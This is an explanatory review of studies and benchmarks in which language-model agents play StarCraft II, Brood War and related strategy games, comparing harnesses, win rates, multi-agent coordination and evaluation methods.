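A model trained on all the games, including defeats, won 28 of 100 test games, while one trained only on victories won 48. Ma and colleagues then ranked the victories by how fully the player had used its available supply, and a model trained on the top quarter won 54. The improvement from 28 to 48 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the one from 48 to 54 could be.

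The 1.8-billion-parameter model also played people in real time on a home computer. It lost all ten games against a professional and all ten against a Grandmaster, won five of ten against a player in the Gold league, and won all ten against a beginner. Ma and colleagues conclude that it plays at Gold level. This conclusion is based on ten games against one Gold player, who had to control every unit by hand while scripts did this for the model.

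### How much of the play was the model's?

Changing the prompt had a larger effect than most changes of model. With a simple prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 12.5% of its games at level 4 and none at level 5. With a prompt that took it through the analysis described above, it won 84% at level 4, 50% at level 5 and 8% at level 6. Testing it with only the simple prompt would have suggested that it could not win at level 5.

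In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) also tested the harness. They gave models in TextStarCraft II a memory of 4,592 moments from five games that a scripted program had won at levels 6 and 7. At each step, their agent, EpicStar, finds moments with the same game time and a similar situation, and can copy what the script did. The language model occasionally proposes further actions.

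GPT-4-Turbo won 15 of 20 games at level 5 with this memory, three more than with chain of summarization, a difference that could be luck. A version without the model's proposals won 24 of 40 games, or 60%, the same as GPT-4-Turbo's win rate in the original benchmark. In Wu and Hu's pseudocode, only the proposal step calls the language model, so this version seems to have played by copying the script alone. The two 60% figures aren't strictly comparable because the maps and parts of the interface were different, but winning 60% of games at level 5 may not require a language model.

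With the proposals allowed, wins rose from 24 to 27 at level 5 and from 7 to 12 at level 6. With 40 games each, neither difference is firm evidence that the model helped.

### SC2Arena: control over every unit

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later removed some of the scripts and let models play all three races and give orders to individual units. Each order names an action, the units and, where necessary, a target. For example, a model can order Stalker 434 to attack building 249. The observation includes positions, and to keep it readable, the code combines the workers into a single entry and lists each unit next to its nearest neighbour. Idle workers still gather resources automatically.

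An agent with more freedom can make more kinds of mistakes. Shen and colleagues' own agent, StarEvolve, divides the work to catch these mistakes. A language model acts as the planner and writes commands in plain English, such as "Build a Barracks". An executor turns them into formal orders. A verifier checks the output of both and sends it back with comments if something is wrong.

The effect was enormous. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played 60 games at level 7 in each of four versions:

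| Version of the harness | Games won | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 2% | 21% |
| Planner, no verifiers | 37% | 19% |
| Verifiers, no planner | 40% | 51% |
| Planner and verifiers | 55% | 48% |

The same model won one game in one setup and 33 in another, and the setups differed in the code and the extra calls around the model. Adding the planner hardly changed the share of valid orders, so it evidently helped in some way other than preventing errors.

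Part of the help was strategic advice. The planner and its verifier receive a list of expert-written rules, some of which appear only when the code detects a certain situation. If supply runs short, for example, the prompt includes an instruction to build more of it immediately. Other rules recommend a second type of soldier once the army has many of the first. One printed example contains the warning that "the enemy will start a fierce attack at 03:00". A model that follows such rules plays better, but part of its plan comes from the experts.

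Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on well-played moments from winning games. They found these moments by scoring every action on how much the player's economy and army grew over the next 30 seconds, with later growth counting less. Training raised the share of valid orders at level 6 from 48% to 86%, and the win rate from 55% to 72%. The ablation suggests that the data came at least partly from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, in which case this was not purely self-improvement.

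Shen and colleagues compare StarEvolve with TextStarCraft II at mismatched difficulty levels. Both papers report results against opponents called "Harder" and "Very Hard", but these are levels 5 and 6 for Ma and colleagues and levels 6 and 7 for Shen and colleagues. StarEvolve's results without fine-tuning, 70% and 85%, are therefore compared with results against weaker opponents, which if anything understates the improvement.

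Two tests at the same level can also differ in difficulty. In the example printed by Shen and colleagues, the map is only 48 by 48 squares and the main bases are 23 squares apart, so an early attack arrives quickly, whereas TextStarCraft II used full-size tournament maps. StarEvolve also won at least as often at level 7 as at level 6, which suggests that the step between these levels matters little to this kind of agent.

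SC2Arena also lets agents play each other. Every agent started at an Elo rating of 1000, and the fine-tuned StarEvolve reached 1211 when playing Terran. But its opponents were models with simple prompts that lacked StarEvolve's planner and verifiers, so the rating reflects the whole system and doesn't show which underlying model is best.

### Looking five seconds ahead

Zhang and colleagues trained a second model, StarWM, to predict what the player will see five seconds after an action. The playing model proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result, and the playing model can then revise its choice. In one case, the playing model proposed building more housing. StarWM predicted that this would use up most of the player's minerals while there was still plenty of room for more units, so the playing model trained a worker instead.

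At level 7, Qwen3-8B alone won none of 20 games. It won two with chain of summarization, four with StarWM and seven with both. The difference between none and seven is clear, but the differences between successive results are too small to rank the methods by wins.

Most of the gain in valid orders came from asking the model to reconsider, which any harness could do. On its own, the model gave valid orders only 25% of the time. Asking it to reconsider raised this to 78%, and adding StarWM's predictions raised it to 82%. The predictions may have helped more with the quality of decisions, since the agent lost fewer units for each enemy it killed.

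A decision took 2 seconds with the model alone and 15 with the full combination, but the delay did no harm because the game paused while the agent chose its action. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is common practice for language-model agents in StarCraft II. Pausing makes the real-time game more like a turn-based one.

### JEV-Star: a fast chooser and a slow planner

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by TextStarCraft II's first author, combines two models to play without pausing the game. JEV picks one option from a list, typically in 0.4 seconds. GPT-6 Astra takes about 28 seconds to write a plan, which then guides JEV until the next one is ready. Scripts again handle building placement and the details of fighting.

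JEV alone failed at level 2. It stayed on one base until the game reached its 20-minute time limit. The harness was partly responsible, because it offered only actions the player could already afford, and a new base costs 400 minerals. JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335, so the option to expand never appeared.

The combined system solved this by using the plan to change the list. When GPT-6's plan included a second base, the code could hide less important purchases until the player had saved enough. In one game at level 7, the plan arrived after 1 minute 34 seconds, and JEV ordered the base at 2:57, as soon as it had the 400 minerals. Similar rules kept the army from turning back immediately after an attack order. In one game, JEV alone had reversed itself within two seconds five times, but the combined system never did so in its four wins.

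Those wins came at levels 5 and 6 and twice at level 7. At level 8, where the opponent has an unfair view of the map, the system lost after ten minutes without ordering an attack. The two wins at level 7 show that a system built on language models can beat the strongest fair opponent without pausing the game, but two games are too few to show how often it would. A system that won a third of its games would still win two in a row one time in nine. All games used the same map and races, and began with eight workers instead of the usual twelve.

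It is also unclear how much GPT-6 contributed. The version with the GPT-6 planner had better descriptions of the options, handled orders differently, and faced different opponents from the version without it. Ma and colleagues say they did not isolate the effect of planning. A simple test would keep the spending and army rules but replace GPT-6's plans with a fixed plan written by an expert.

The same paper also reports a test without scripted micro, in which JEV chose an action for each unit separately in 35 small battle scenarios, played three times each. JEV alone won 3 of the 105 battles, and with a plan from GPT-6 it won 7. With the plan, the share of enemies killed also rose, from 17% to 38%.

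Soldiers often have to wait before firing again, and skilled players use that time to move them away from enemies that fight at close range. The logs show that JEV took only 63 of 930 clear opportunities to do this. The game also rejected 500 healing orders because another healer was already treating the same patient. Each unit's choice was sensible by itself, but nothing coordinated them.

These battles aren't directly comparable with full games, because their forces are fixed, whereas a player in a full game can win a fight by bringing a larger army. Still, the contrast limits what we can conclude about the models from their wins at level 7. In those games they played well at the part that the harness left to them, but they mostly lost when they also had to control the fighting.

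### The same agents under one protocol

The studies so far differ in model, map, race and opponent, so their win rates can't be compared directly. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three earlier StarCraft II agents for another strategy game, Beyond All Reason, and gave them the same information, opponents and underlying model. The three are chain of summarization, SwarmBrain, which combines a language model with automatic reflexes, and LLM-PySC2, which divides one army among several models. Kim and colleagues also added their own agent, RTSGameAgent, which groups soldiers and gives each group a plan with conditions, such as retreating when its health is low.

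These are the win rates in duels against the easiest of three opponents, with 30 games for each entry:

| Harness | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of summarization | 17% | 0% | 3% |
| LLM-PySC2 | 43% | 7% | 13% |
| SwarmBrain | 80% | 53% | 10% |
| RTSGameAgent | 100% | 67% | 57% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash's win rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the harness. The choice of model matters about as much, since the win rates of eight models in RTSGameAgent ranged from 20% to 100%. The effect of the harness also depends on the model. SwarmBrain was far better than LLM-PySC2 with two of the models, but not with GPT-5.6 Terra. A ranking of models made with one harness may therefore not hold for another.

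The low scores for chain of summarization may partly reflect a change in how attacks start. In TextStarCraft II, the model could order an attack, but in the rebuilt version a script sends the whole army to attack after 20 minutes, regardless of the model's output. Benchmark designers also have more opportunity to tune their own agent than other people's, though Kim and colleagues list most of their changes.

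They report a 90% interval for each win rate and note that zero wins in 30 games is still consistent with a true rate of about 8%. They warn that many differences between models in their shorter test scenarios may be due to chance, and they base their claims on patterns that recur across levels.

People who used the same interface won every duel, even at the highest level. The gap was widest in games with more players. On a team of three against four, the best agent won 17% of games at the easiest level, and in a four-player free-for-all it won 20%. People won at least 70% at every level of both. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models are bad at coordinating with allies. The three-against-four result is weak evidence for that, because the model's allies are scripted and no better than its enemies. Its team is a player short, so it could lose because the model isn't strong enough to make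 up the difference, even if it coordinates well.

Kim and colleagues also varied the time between calls to the model. They settled on one call per minute of game time in full games and one every three seconds in short battles. Shorter intervals improved results little or not at all, while longer ones led to fewer wins, especially in full games. Kim and colleagues tested this only with RTSGameAgent. Its groups can follow their conditional plans between calls, and it calls the model early in an emergency. The rebuilt agents had to use the same intervals without those aids, so one call per minute may have handicapped them more.

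The game also pauses during each call to the model, so the experiment measures how often an agent needs to think, not how fast. An agent that thinks for 15 seconds loses no game time here, but it could fall well behind if the clock kept running, as it does in tournaments for the older game StarCraft: Brood War.

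## LLM-PySC2: several models sharing one army

In most of the systems so far, one language model commands a whole side. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) divides the job among several models, which play one side of StarCraft II together and coordinate by sending each other messages. It also removes most of the scripts that handle building and fighting in TextStarCraft II. Without them, the game is much harder for the models, and it is difficult to tell whether they fail at teamwork or at the game itself.

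### Who controls what

There are four kinds of agent:

- the Commander decides when and where the army fights
- the Developer trains soldiers, starts research and decides what to build
- the Builder controls the workers who construct buildings and picks the exact positions
- up to ten combat groups control the soldiers, with certain types of unit assigned to each group

For example, one group has the Zealots, which fight at close range, and another has the Stalkers, which shoot. The agent for a combat group receives the position and health of its own units and of everything near them, along with wiki entries on the relevant unit types. The Commander gets a summary of the whole game. In the full version, it can't directly order the soldiers to attack and is prompted to direct the other agents by message.

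The models give orders through PySC2, a programming interface to the game with about 500 functions for the three races. LLM-PySC2 translates more than 100 text commands for the Protoss into these functions. A command can name a unit, a point on the screen or a point on the overview map, so a model can make a single Stalker teleport to a particular spot.

### Messages and waiting time

To send a message, an agent writes the recipient's name and the text. The code adds the message, word for word, to the recipient's next observation. Agents can also post to shared channels.

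With ten agents, asking one model after another would take ten times as long as asking one. LLM-PySC2 therefore sends all the requests at once, in separate threads, and moves on when every agent has answered. If agent $i$ takes $t_i$ seconds, the wait is

$$\max(t_1, \dots, t_n) \quad \text{instead of} \quad t_1 + \dots + t_n.$$

Ten agents that each need five seconds to reply take five seconds in total because they work in parallel. Li and colleagues call the waiting time constant, which is nearly right, but a larger team is more likely to include one slow reply that delays the whole team.

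The disadvantage is that no agent knows what its teammates are deciding at the same moment. A message arrives one step after it is sent, and the reply arrives one step after that. In one printed prompt, a combat group has to give its orders for the next ten seconds. At that pace, a Commander who asks the group a question would get the answer about 20 seconds of game time later, when many fights are already over.

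### Full games

Li and colleagues ran full games with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in three setups. With simple control, the Commander orders the whole army to attack, defend or retreat, and scripts handle the rest. With simple building, the Developer names a building and the code places it. The table gives win rates against the built-in AI, each based on 12 games.

| Setup | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
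|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control, simple building | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Combat groups, simple building | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple control, separate Builder | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Twelve games is a small sample, and by Wilson's formula, zero wins in 12 is consistent with a true win rate of up to 24%. But at level 3, wins fell from 11 to none. If the setups were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments.

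The team did worse as soon as it had more members. Li and colleagues attribute this to both the greater need for collaboration and the larger set of actions. The table can't show how much of the decline comes from poor coordination, because each harder setup adds both agents and finer actions.

Judging from the printed logs, the finer actions seem to have caused much of the poor performance. The Builder often chose invalid or dangerous positions. In one reply it ordered two buildings one square apart, where they would overlap, while the team had 3,850 unspent minerals. The Zealot group had trouble with a command that takes two units, the attacker and the target. In one log, it named the same unit as both in every excerpt from step 60 to step 200, and from step 100 on, all its attack orders in the excerpts had this error. A model could make these mistakes without any teammates.

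A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time. For building, there are four combinations, and the published results cover two of them, shown here with their win rates at level 3:

| | Code finds the position | Model picks the exact position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | 92% | not tested |
| Separate Builder | not tested | 0% |

LLM-PySC2 has a mode in which the Builder names a nearby building and the code finds a free spot next to it, but Li and colleagues report no results for it. If a team with a separate Builder still won most of its games in this mode, the problem would be the exact placement, not the extra agent. The equivalent test for the army would give one model detailed control of every unit. That model would need a much longer prompt, so researchers would have to check that the prompt's length didn't cause the losses.

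### Small battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles between fixed armies, with no economy. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the most popular benchmarks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the original version, a separate agent controls each unit.

Li and colleagues gave six of these battles to six language models, which played each battle 20 times (50 for GPT-3.5-Turbo). Besides the win rate, they report a kill/death ratio:

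$$KD = \frac{\text{value of the enemy units killed}}{\text{value of the own units lost}}$$

A team that destroys units worth 600 and loses units worth 1,000 has a ratio of 0.6. The ratio can show differences between models that all lose. These are the best results that any of the six models achieved:

| Own army | Enemy army | Highest win rate | Highest KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 25% | 0.81 |
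| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 4% | 0.48 |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 50% | 1.01 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0% | 0.35 |
| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 5% | 0.56 |
| 3 Stalkers | 3 Zealots | 0% | 0.15 |

Li and colleagues advise against comparing these results with those of trained agents. The language models control soldiers in groups, instead of using one agent per soldier, and give orders at a different rate. The trained agents have also practised the battles, which the language models played zero-shot.

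According to the paper's list of settings, a single agent controls the whole army in each of these battles. They therefore test how well one model handles several units, whereas the original SMAC tested coordination between agents.

This makes the results useful for interpreting the full games. In the last battle in the table, the Stalkers should keep moving away from the Zealots between shots. The models left them standing still, and every model lost every game. Poor communication can't explain these losses, because there was no other model to communicate with. Trouble with detailed control may therefore be enough to explain the zeros at level 3, though a full game differs from a small battle in many other ways. JEV-Star's later defeats in small battles also suggest that control is a problem.

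The single agent also affects how to interpret the paper's clearest example of bad teamwork. In the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the Stalkers sometimes fled, and the Zealots died sooner because they fought the whole enemy army alone. Retreating can be sensible for a Stalker, but here only if the Zealots retreated too. Li and colleagues attribute the mistake to "the agent for Stalkers", but if their list of settings is right, one model gave both sets of orders. The model would then have failed to make one plan for the whole army, and better messages between agents wouldn't have helped.

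Li and colleagues also designed eight battles in which units have to use special abilities, and reported results for seven. In one, three Phoenixes must kill at least seven enemy workers within a minute. Phoenixes are aircraft that can only hit flying targets, so they must first lift each worker into the air with a beam. In an example printed in the paper, the model lifted and killed one worker, then ordered attacks on workers still on the ground. No model won more than 10% of these games.

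Four of the battles have a single agent and the rest have several, but the battles with several agents weren't consistently harder. A single agent with 12 Stalkers lost every game, whichever model it used. Three agents apparently shared a fleet with supporting Stalkers, which won 72% of its games with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This shows that a divided army can win, but not that dividing an army is harmless, because the armies and enemies were different.

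The larger models were not reliably better. In the battle with the fleet, Llama-3.1-405B won 15% of its games and Llama-3.1-70B won 30%, a difference of three games. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also lost most of their duels in Kim and colleagues' rebuilt version of LLM-PySC2.

### Bad messages and unconditional trust

Some of the faults in the full games involve several agents. Li and colleagues found that the agents sent each other a lot of unnecessary and wrong information. In one log, the Developer told the Commander that a building was 64% complete, then 87% in the next step. Such updates lengthen every prompt and could easily obscure a useful warning.

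The LLM-PySC2 paper also found that agents tend to trust their teammates unconditionally and ignore possible errors in what they are told. In its main example, the team already had 20 Zealots and 3,230 unspent minerals after seven and a half minutes when the Commander asked for more Zealots. The Developer could see in its prompt that it could afford several stronger types of soldier, but it ordered Zealots anyway and didn't tell the Commander about the alternatives.

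The printed messages include a more striking case, which the paper doesn't discuss. Around step 90 of a game, the Commander asked for more Zealots to fight the enemy's Mutalisks, which are flying units that Zealots can't hit. The Developer promised the Zealots, and the Zealot group repeatedly reported that it was focusing its fire on the Mutalisks as instructed. In the excerpts, the Developer first sends Stalkers against the Mutalisks at step 175, about 14 minutes later if each step lasted ten seconds. The wiki entries in the prompts list which targets a unit can hit, so the Zealot group probably had the information it needed to object.

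"Trust" may not be the right word. Under the standard prompt, each agent must complete the tasks its superior assigns, so an agent that carries out a bad order may believe the order is good or may only be following the prompt. To distinguish the two, researchers could send an agent a false report, such as that the enemy has no aircraft, when its own observation shows otherwise. They could vary whether the report comes from a superior or an equal, and whether the prompt includes an instruction to obey. An agent that acted on a false report from an equal, without any instruction to obey, would be too trusting in the ordinary sense.

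Either way, the other agents did not act as a check on the Commander. In a team like this, one agent's mistake can spread to all the others, and a single malicious agent could presumably do a lot of harm.

Agents also misread their own situation. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of such errors, all of which they call hallucinations:

- giving orders that aren't valid
- mistaking allied units for enemies
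- confusing screen coordinates with map coordinates

Confusing allies with enemies or using the wrong coordinates is especially dangerous with weapons that hit a whole area, and the models sometimes damaged their own side. In one case, a combat group ordered to a point on the overview map tried to attack the enemy with a psionic storm, but it mixed up the two coordinate systems and the storm landed in the wrong place.

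Errors of judgement were common too. In one game, two Zealots faced 16 enemies, nine of them Stalkers. The model tried to finish off a badly wounded enemy when it should have retreated. Since the other agents rely on a combat group's reports, a misjudgement like this can mislead them too.

### Later systems

Much of the later progress came from improving a single decision-maker, not from better coordination between agents. Qi, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting*, built on LLM-PySC2 but used simple control and simple building. They borrowed an old technique from game programming, the state machine, in which a character is always in one of a few states and rules determine when it switches. In their version:

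1. The prompt describes states such as "aggressive" and "defensive" in plain English, with conditions for switching and suitable actions for each.
2. The model reads the current observation together with the strategy it saved earlier.
3. It chooses a state and a list of actions, and can also name a type of unit to prioritize.
4. The code carries out the actions and saves the strategy for the next prompt.

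The saved strategy helps the model stick to a plan instead of starting afresh at every step. With DeepSeek-V3, the system won all its games up to level 5, 80% at level 6 and 60% at level 7. Seven minutes into the game, Zealots made up 36% of its units, compared with 58% for the baseline.

Qi and colleagues compare their win rates with those of GPT-4o-mini in the original LLM-PySC2, which were 8% at level 6 and 0% at level 7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a stronger model. They don't state how many games they played, and they leave coordination between agents to future work. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar win rate with one commander and their predictive model StarWM, which raised Qwen3-32B from 4 wins in 20 games to 10 at level 7.

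*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes SEMA, a system with several agents, only one of which gives orders. An evaluation agent looks up similar past situations and passes on what worked. After each game, a policy agent writes a short review, which becomes advice for the next game. The code also removes seemingly unimportant details from the observation so the model can answer faster.

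Each method played 50 games per map, all with one agent in command. In a battle of three soldiers against three, SEMA won 88% of its games, compared with 40% for a single model without these additions. Without the policy agent, which learns from earlier games, SEMA won only 47%. Without the shortened observations, it won 50%, and the time per decision rose from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds, which allows about seven decisions in a ten-second battle instead of 20.

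SEMA's advantage was less clear in the largest battle, with 25 soldiers on each side, where it won 68% of games and a simple rule-based program won 55%. That difference could be due to chance. Some of the reported win rates, such as 55% and 95%, are impossible with exactly 50 games. In full games, Ma, Peng and colleagues tested only levels 1 and 2, where SEMA won at least 94% of games. GPT-4o-mini had already won all its games at those levels with simple control and building.

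They also compared SEMA with HIMA, the system from *Society Of Mind Meets Real-time Strategy* (2025), which trains several specialists on expert games and puts a Strategic Planner in charge of them. HIMA did almost as well as SEMA in the full games but won only 10% of the largest battles, where its prompts were about 15 times as long as SEMA's.

Hong and colleagues kept the division into separate agents and extended LLM-PySC2 to all three races. Their benchmark has 12 scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. In one, a strong enemy force attacks the player's base while the player's seven Zealots are too far away to save it. The solution is to threaten the enemy's base. The attackers then rush home at different speeds, so they arrive in small groups that the Zealots can defeat.

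GPT-3.5 agents failed all 12 scenarios, although their prompts mostly explained the stratagem. Trained agents won no games in nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario. A high win rate didn't always mean that an agent had used the intended plan. One algorithm won 93% of its games in a scenario about a surprise attack, but replays showed that it had won some other way. Hong and colleagues therefore also measure behavior such as how often agents use special abilities. In a scenario where the player can trap enemies by raising and lowering a barrier, human experts raised and lowered it once, while the trained agents usually did so hundreds of times.

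## Brood War contests: playing in real time and writing the player

Programmers have long written programs, called bots, to play StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 predecessor of StarCraft II. Two contests from 2026 use Brood War to test language models. In Brood War Bench, the models play live, and the game doesn't pause while they think. In StarSkirmish Bench, they have an hour to write a bot, which then plays without them. GPT-6 Astra came first in both, but it played like a beginner in the live games, and the best human-written bots beat its bots more than nine times in ten.

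### Playing live

The live contest in *Brood War Bench* grew out of a version of the game that Swerdlow had built for people to play only through a coding agent, a tool such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model writes and runs software. Friends who had hardly ever played StarCraft did surprisingly well. They said they had just told the agent to attack, and it had built a small army and done the rest. In the benchmark, the agents play each other without human players.

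Each entry is a model at one effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before it acts. Every entry played 18 games. There were 171 games in all, exactly the number needed for 19 entries to meet once each. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at three settings:

| Model | Effort | Wins in 18 games | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
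| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | highest | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | highest | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

Winning 18 of 18 games is consistent with a true win rate as low as 82% by Wilson's formula. The three Astra entries together give better evidence of Astra's lead. They lost six games in total. If each pair of entries met once, three of those losses were to another version of Astra, so Astra lost only 3 of its 48 games against other models.

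The other models were weak opponents, though. Swerdlow judges that none of the models, including Astra, played beyond a beginner's level, and that a beginner who built cannons in the enemy's base early on would have won every game. No humans played in the contest to confirm this, but the recorded games make it plausible. The Codex agents were slow to develop new technology and sent basic soldiers into defended bases one or two at a time. Claude Fable, which won 15 games, tried harder to build an economy and reach advanced units, but it didn't always turn them into an army. These agents had to direct their soldiers in battle, which Ma and colleagues did not require of the models in TextStarCraft II.

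### Why thinking longer can lose

Most of the StarCraft II tests pause the game during each call to the model, so a slow answer doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage. In Brood War Bench, an agent that takes a minute to answer leaves its money unspent and its soldiers without orders for that minute. The situation may also have changed by the time it acts.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a decision is worth $t/(t+10)$ after $t$ seconds of thought, so that 10 seconds give half the possible value and further thought adds less and less. Suppose also that reading the state of the game and sending orders takes 5 seconds each time. In a game that waits, the number of decisions doesn't depend on $t$, and more thought is always better. In a game that doesn't wait, the agent makes $60/(t+5)$ decisions per minute, which together are worth

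$$V(t) = \frac{60}{t+5} \times \frac{t}{t+10}.$$

The derivative is zero where $t^2 = 5 \times 10$, so the best thinking time is about 7 seconds. An agent that thinks for 7 seconds gets a value of 2.1 per minute, while one that thinks for 60 seconds gets only 0.8, although each of its decisions is about twice as good.

Some of the best play in the contest worked by wasting the opponent's time. Codex agents often sent a Probe, a Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. One Probe is a minor threat, but the opposing agent often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime.

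Swerdlow found that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based. Newer ones were more aware that thinking takes time but sometimes made the same mistake, which Swerdlow suggests may be why some lower effort settings did better. The table is weak evidence for this. GPT-5.6 Sol won two fewer games at the highest setting than at medium, which could easily be luck, and Astra did best at the highest setting. Even Astra's rise from 14 wins to 18 could be luck, since a gap that large would occur about one time in ten if the setting made no difference. Both models did take fewer actions per minute at higher effort. They also cost less per game, presumably because they ran fewer times.

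Grok 4.6 is the most extreme case of inaction, but long reasoning probably wasn't the main cause. In one 43-minute game, it produced 11,138 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, sent only six batches of commands, and never fielded a soldier. At 50 tokens per second, a moderate speed for a language model, that much reasoning takes less than four minutes, so the agent was apparently neither reasoning nor acting for most of the game. This fits Swerdlow's view that the problem in such games was less bad strategy than a failure to keep observing and acting.

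The live games also produced an unplanned coordination problem. Codex often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control, but they communicated little. As a result, the army's controller sent each new soldier straight into an attack while the other subagents were planning a larger army. LLM-PySC2 had the opposite problem, with agents sending each other too many useless messages. Codex coordinated its subagents much better when Swerdlow helped direct it.

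### Writing the player in advance

A model can avoid losing time to thinking during the game by doing all its thinking beforehand. LLM Skirmish (2026) used this approach with a simpler strategy game, in which players write their strategies in JavaScript. Five models played five-round tournaments and could review their results and revise their code after each round. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches and GPT-5.2 won 68.

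The organisers simulated matches between all 125 scripts to see whether the code improved. For four of the five models, scripts from the last round won more often than those from the first, by between 6 and 20 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's first scripts won 70% of their matches, the highest rate of any model, but its later ones won only 15%. It had loaded more old match results into its prompt than the other models did, and the organisers suspect that this overload hurt its performance. They also consider it possible that the harness suited the model badly.

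McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, applied the same idea to Brood War, where models can compete with bots that people have improved for years. All games are Protoss against Protoss, on three maps. The hour goes like this:

1. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines. It also gets the source code of three simple demo bots.
2. It writes C++ code, compiles it and plays practice games against opponents in five tiers. The lowest tier has the demo bots, and the highest has Stardust, the top human-written bot.
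3. It reads a report of each game, with details such as when buildings went up and how fights ended, and revises its code.
4. When the hour is over, the harness collects whatever bot is in the folder. A model that is halfway through a change at that moment may be left with a broken bot.

The finished bot can react on every frame of the game, 24 times a second, so the model's slowness doesn't matter once play begins. But a model that reasons at length has less time to practise in the hour before play.

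In the first version, from September 2026, ten models wrote five bots each. These 50 bots, the three demo bots and nine human-written ones all played each other six times, and McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to the results. Under the Elo convention, a bot with rating $R$ beats one with rating $R_i$ with probability

$$P(R, R_i) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}.$$

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. With $R$ as the average rating of a model's five bots, McPheeters averaged this probability over the twelve bots that weren't written by models. Calling that average $G(R)$, the score was

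$$100 \times \frac{G(R) - G(R_{\text{weakest demo}})}{G(R_{\text{Stardust}}) - G(R_{\text{weakest demo}})}.$$

Stardust scores 100 by definition, and the weakest demo bot scores 0. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first among the models.

### What changed in version 0.2

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) replaced the ratings in October with plain win rates. Each bot now plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents: ten human-written bots and the three demo bots. A bot's score no longer depends on which other models take part, so McPheeters can add a model without replaying the other models' games.

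The same score means different things in the two versions. In version 0.2, a bot that always beats the demo bots would score 23 points even if it won no games against human-written bots. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 37 and 39. If they won all their games against the demo bots, they won only about a fifth of their games against human-written bots.

In September, every model ran in the same third-party harness at "high" effort, while in October each ran in its own developer's coding tool at the highest effort available. The new setup presumably gives a better measure of what each model can do, since a shared harness may suit some models better than others. However, the benchmark now compares combinations of model and tool. GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in version 0.2, but the harness, effort and scoring had all changed, so we can't tell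 why the two were no longer tied.

GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost. The best and worst bots from Gemini 4 Argon's five runs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra, so Argon's average is uncertain by several points.

No model came close to the best human-written bots. Astra's bots won 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270. McPheeters gives the one-hour limit as one reason, but also notes that tournaments for human-written bots are considerably harder than these matches on three two-player maps.

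### Practice and what nine models can show

According to McPheeters, the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon played these bots early in the hour, while still losing to them. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

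A comparison of nine models can't establish that hard practice helps, though it plausibly does. Even a correlation of 0.7 over nine cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. The nine models also aren't fully independent, since four are Claude models and three are from OpenAI. A more capable model may both write better bots and choose stronger practice opponents because easy wins are less informative, in which case hard practice would be a sign of ability rather than the cause of the score. McPheeters could test whether practice helps by assigning some runs of a single model to strong practice opponents and others to weak ones.

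Another problem with practice in version 0.2 is that the practice tiers contain the same 13 bots that determine the score. A model can therefore tune its bot to how these opponents play, and may do so more successfully the more it plays them. In the first version, the bots also faced dozens of bots by other models that they had never played, but version 0.2 dropped those games. Adding a few unfamiliar opponents to the final matches would show how much of the score comes from such tuning. By Garrido-Merchán's argument, the test is also formally close to a single-agent one, because the only opponents left are fixed programs.

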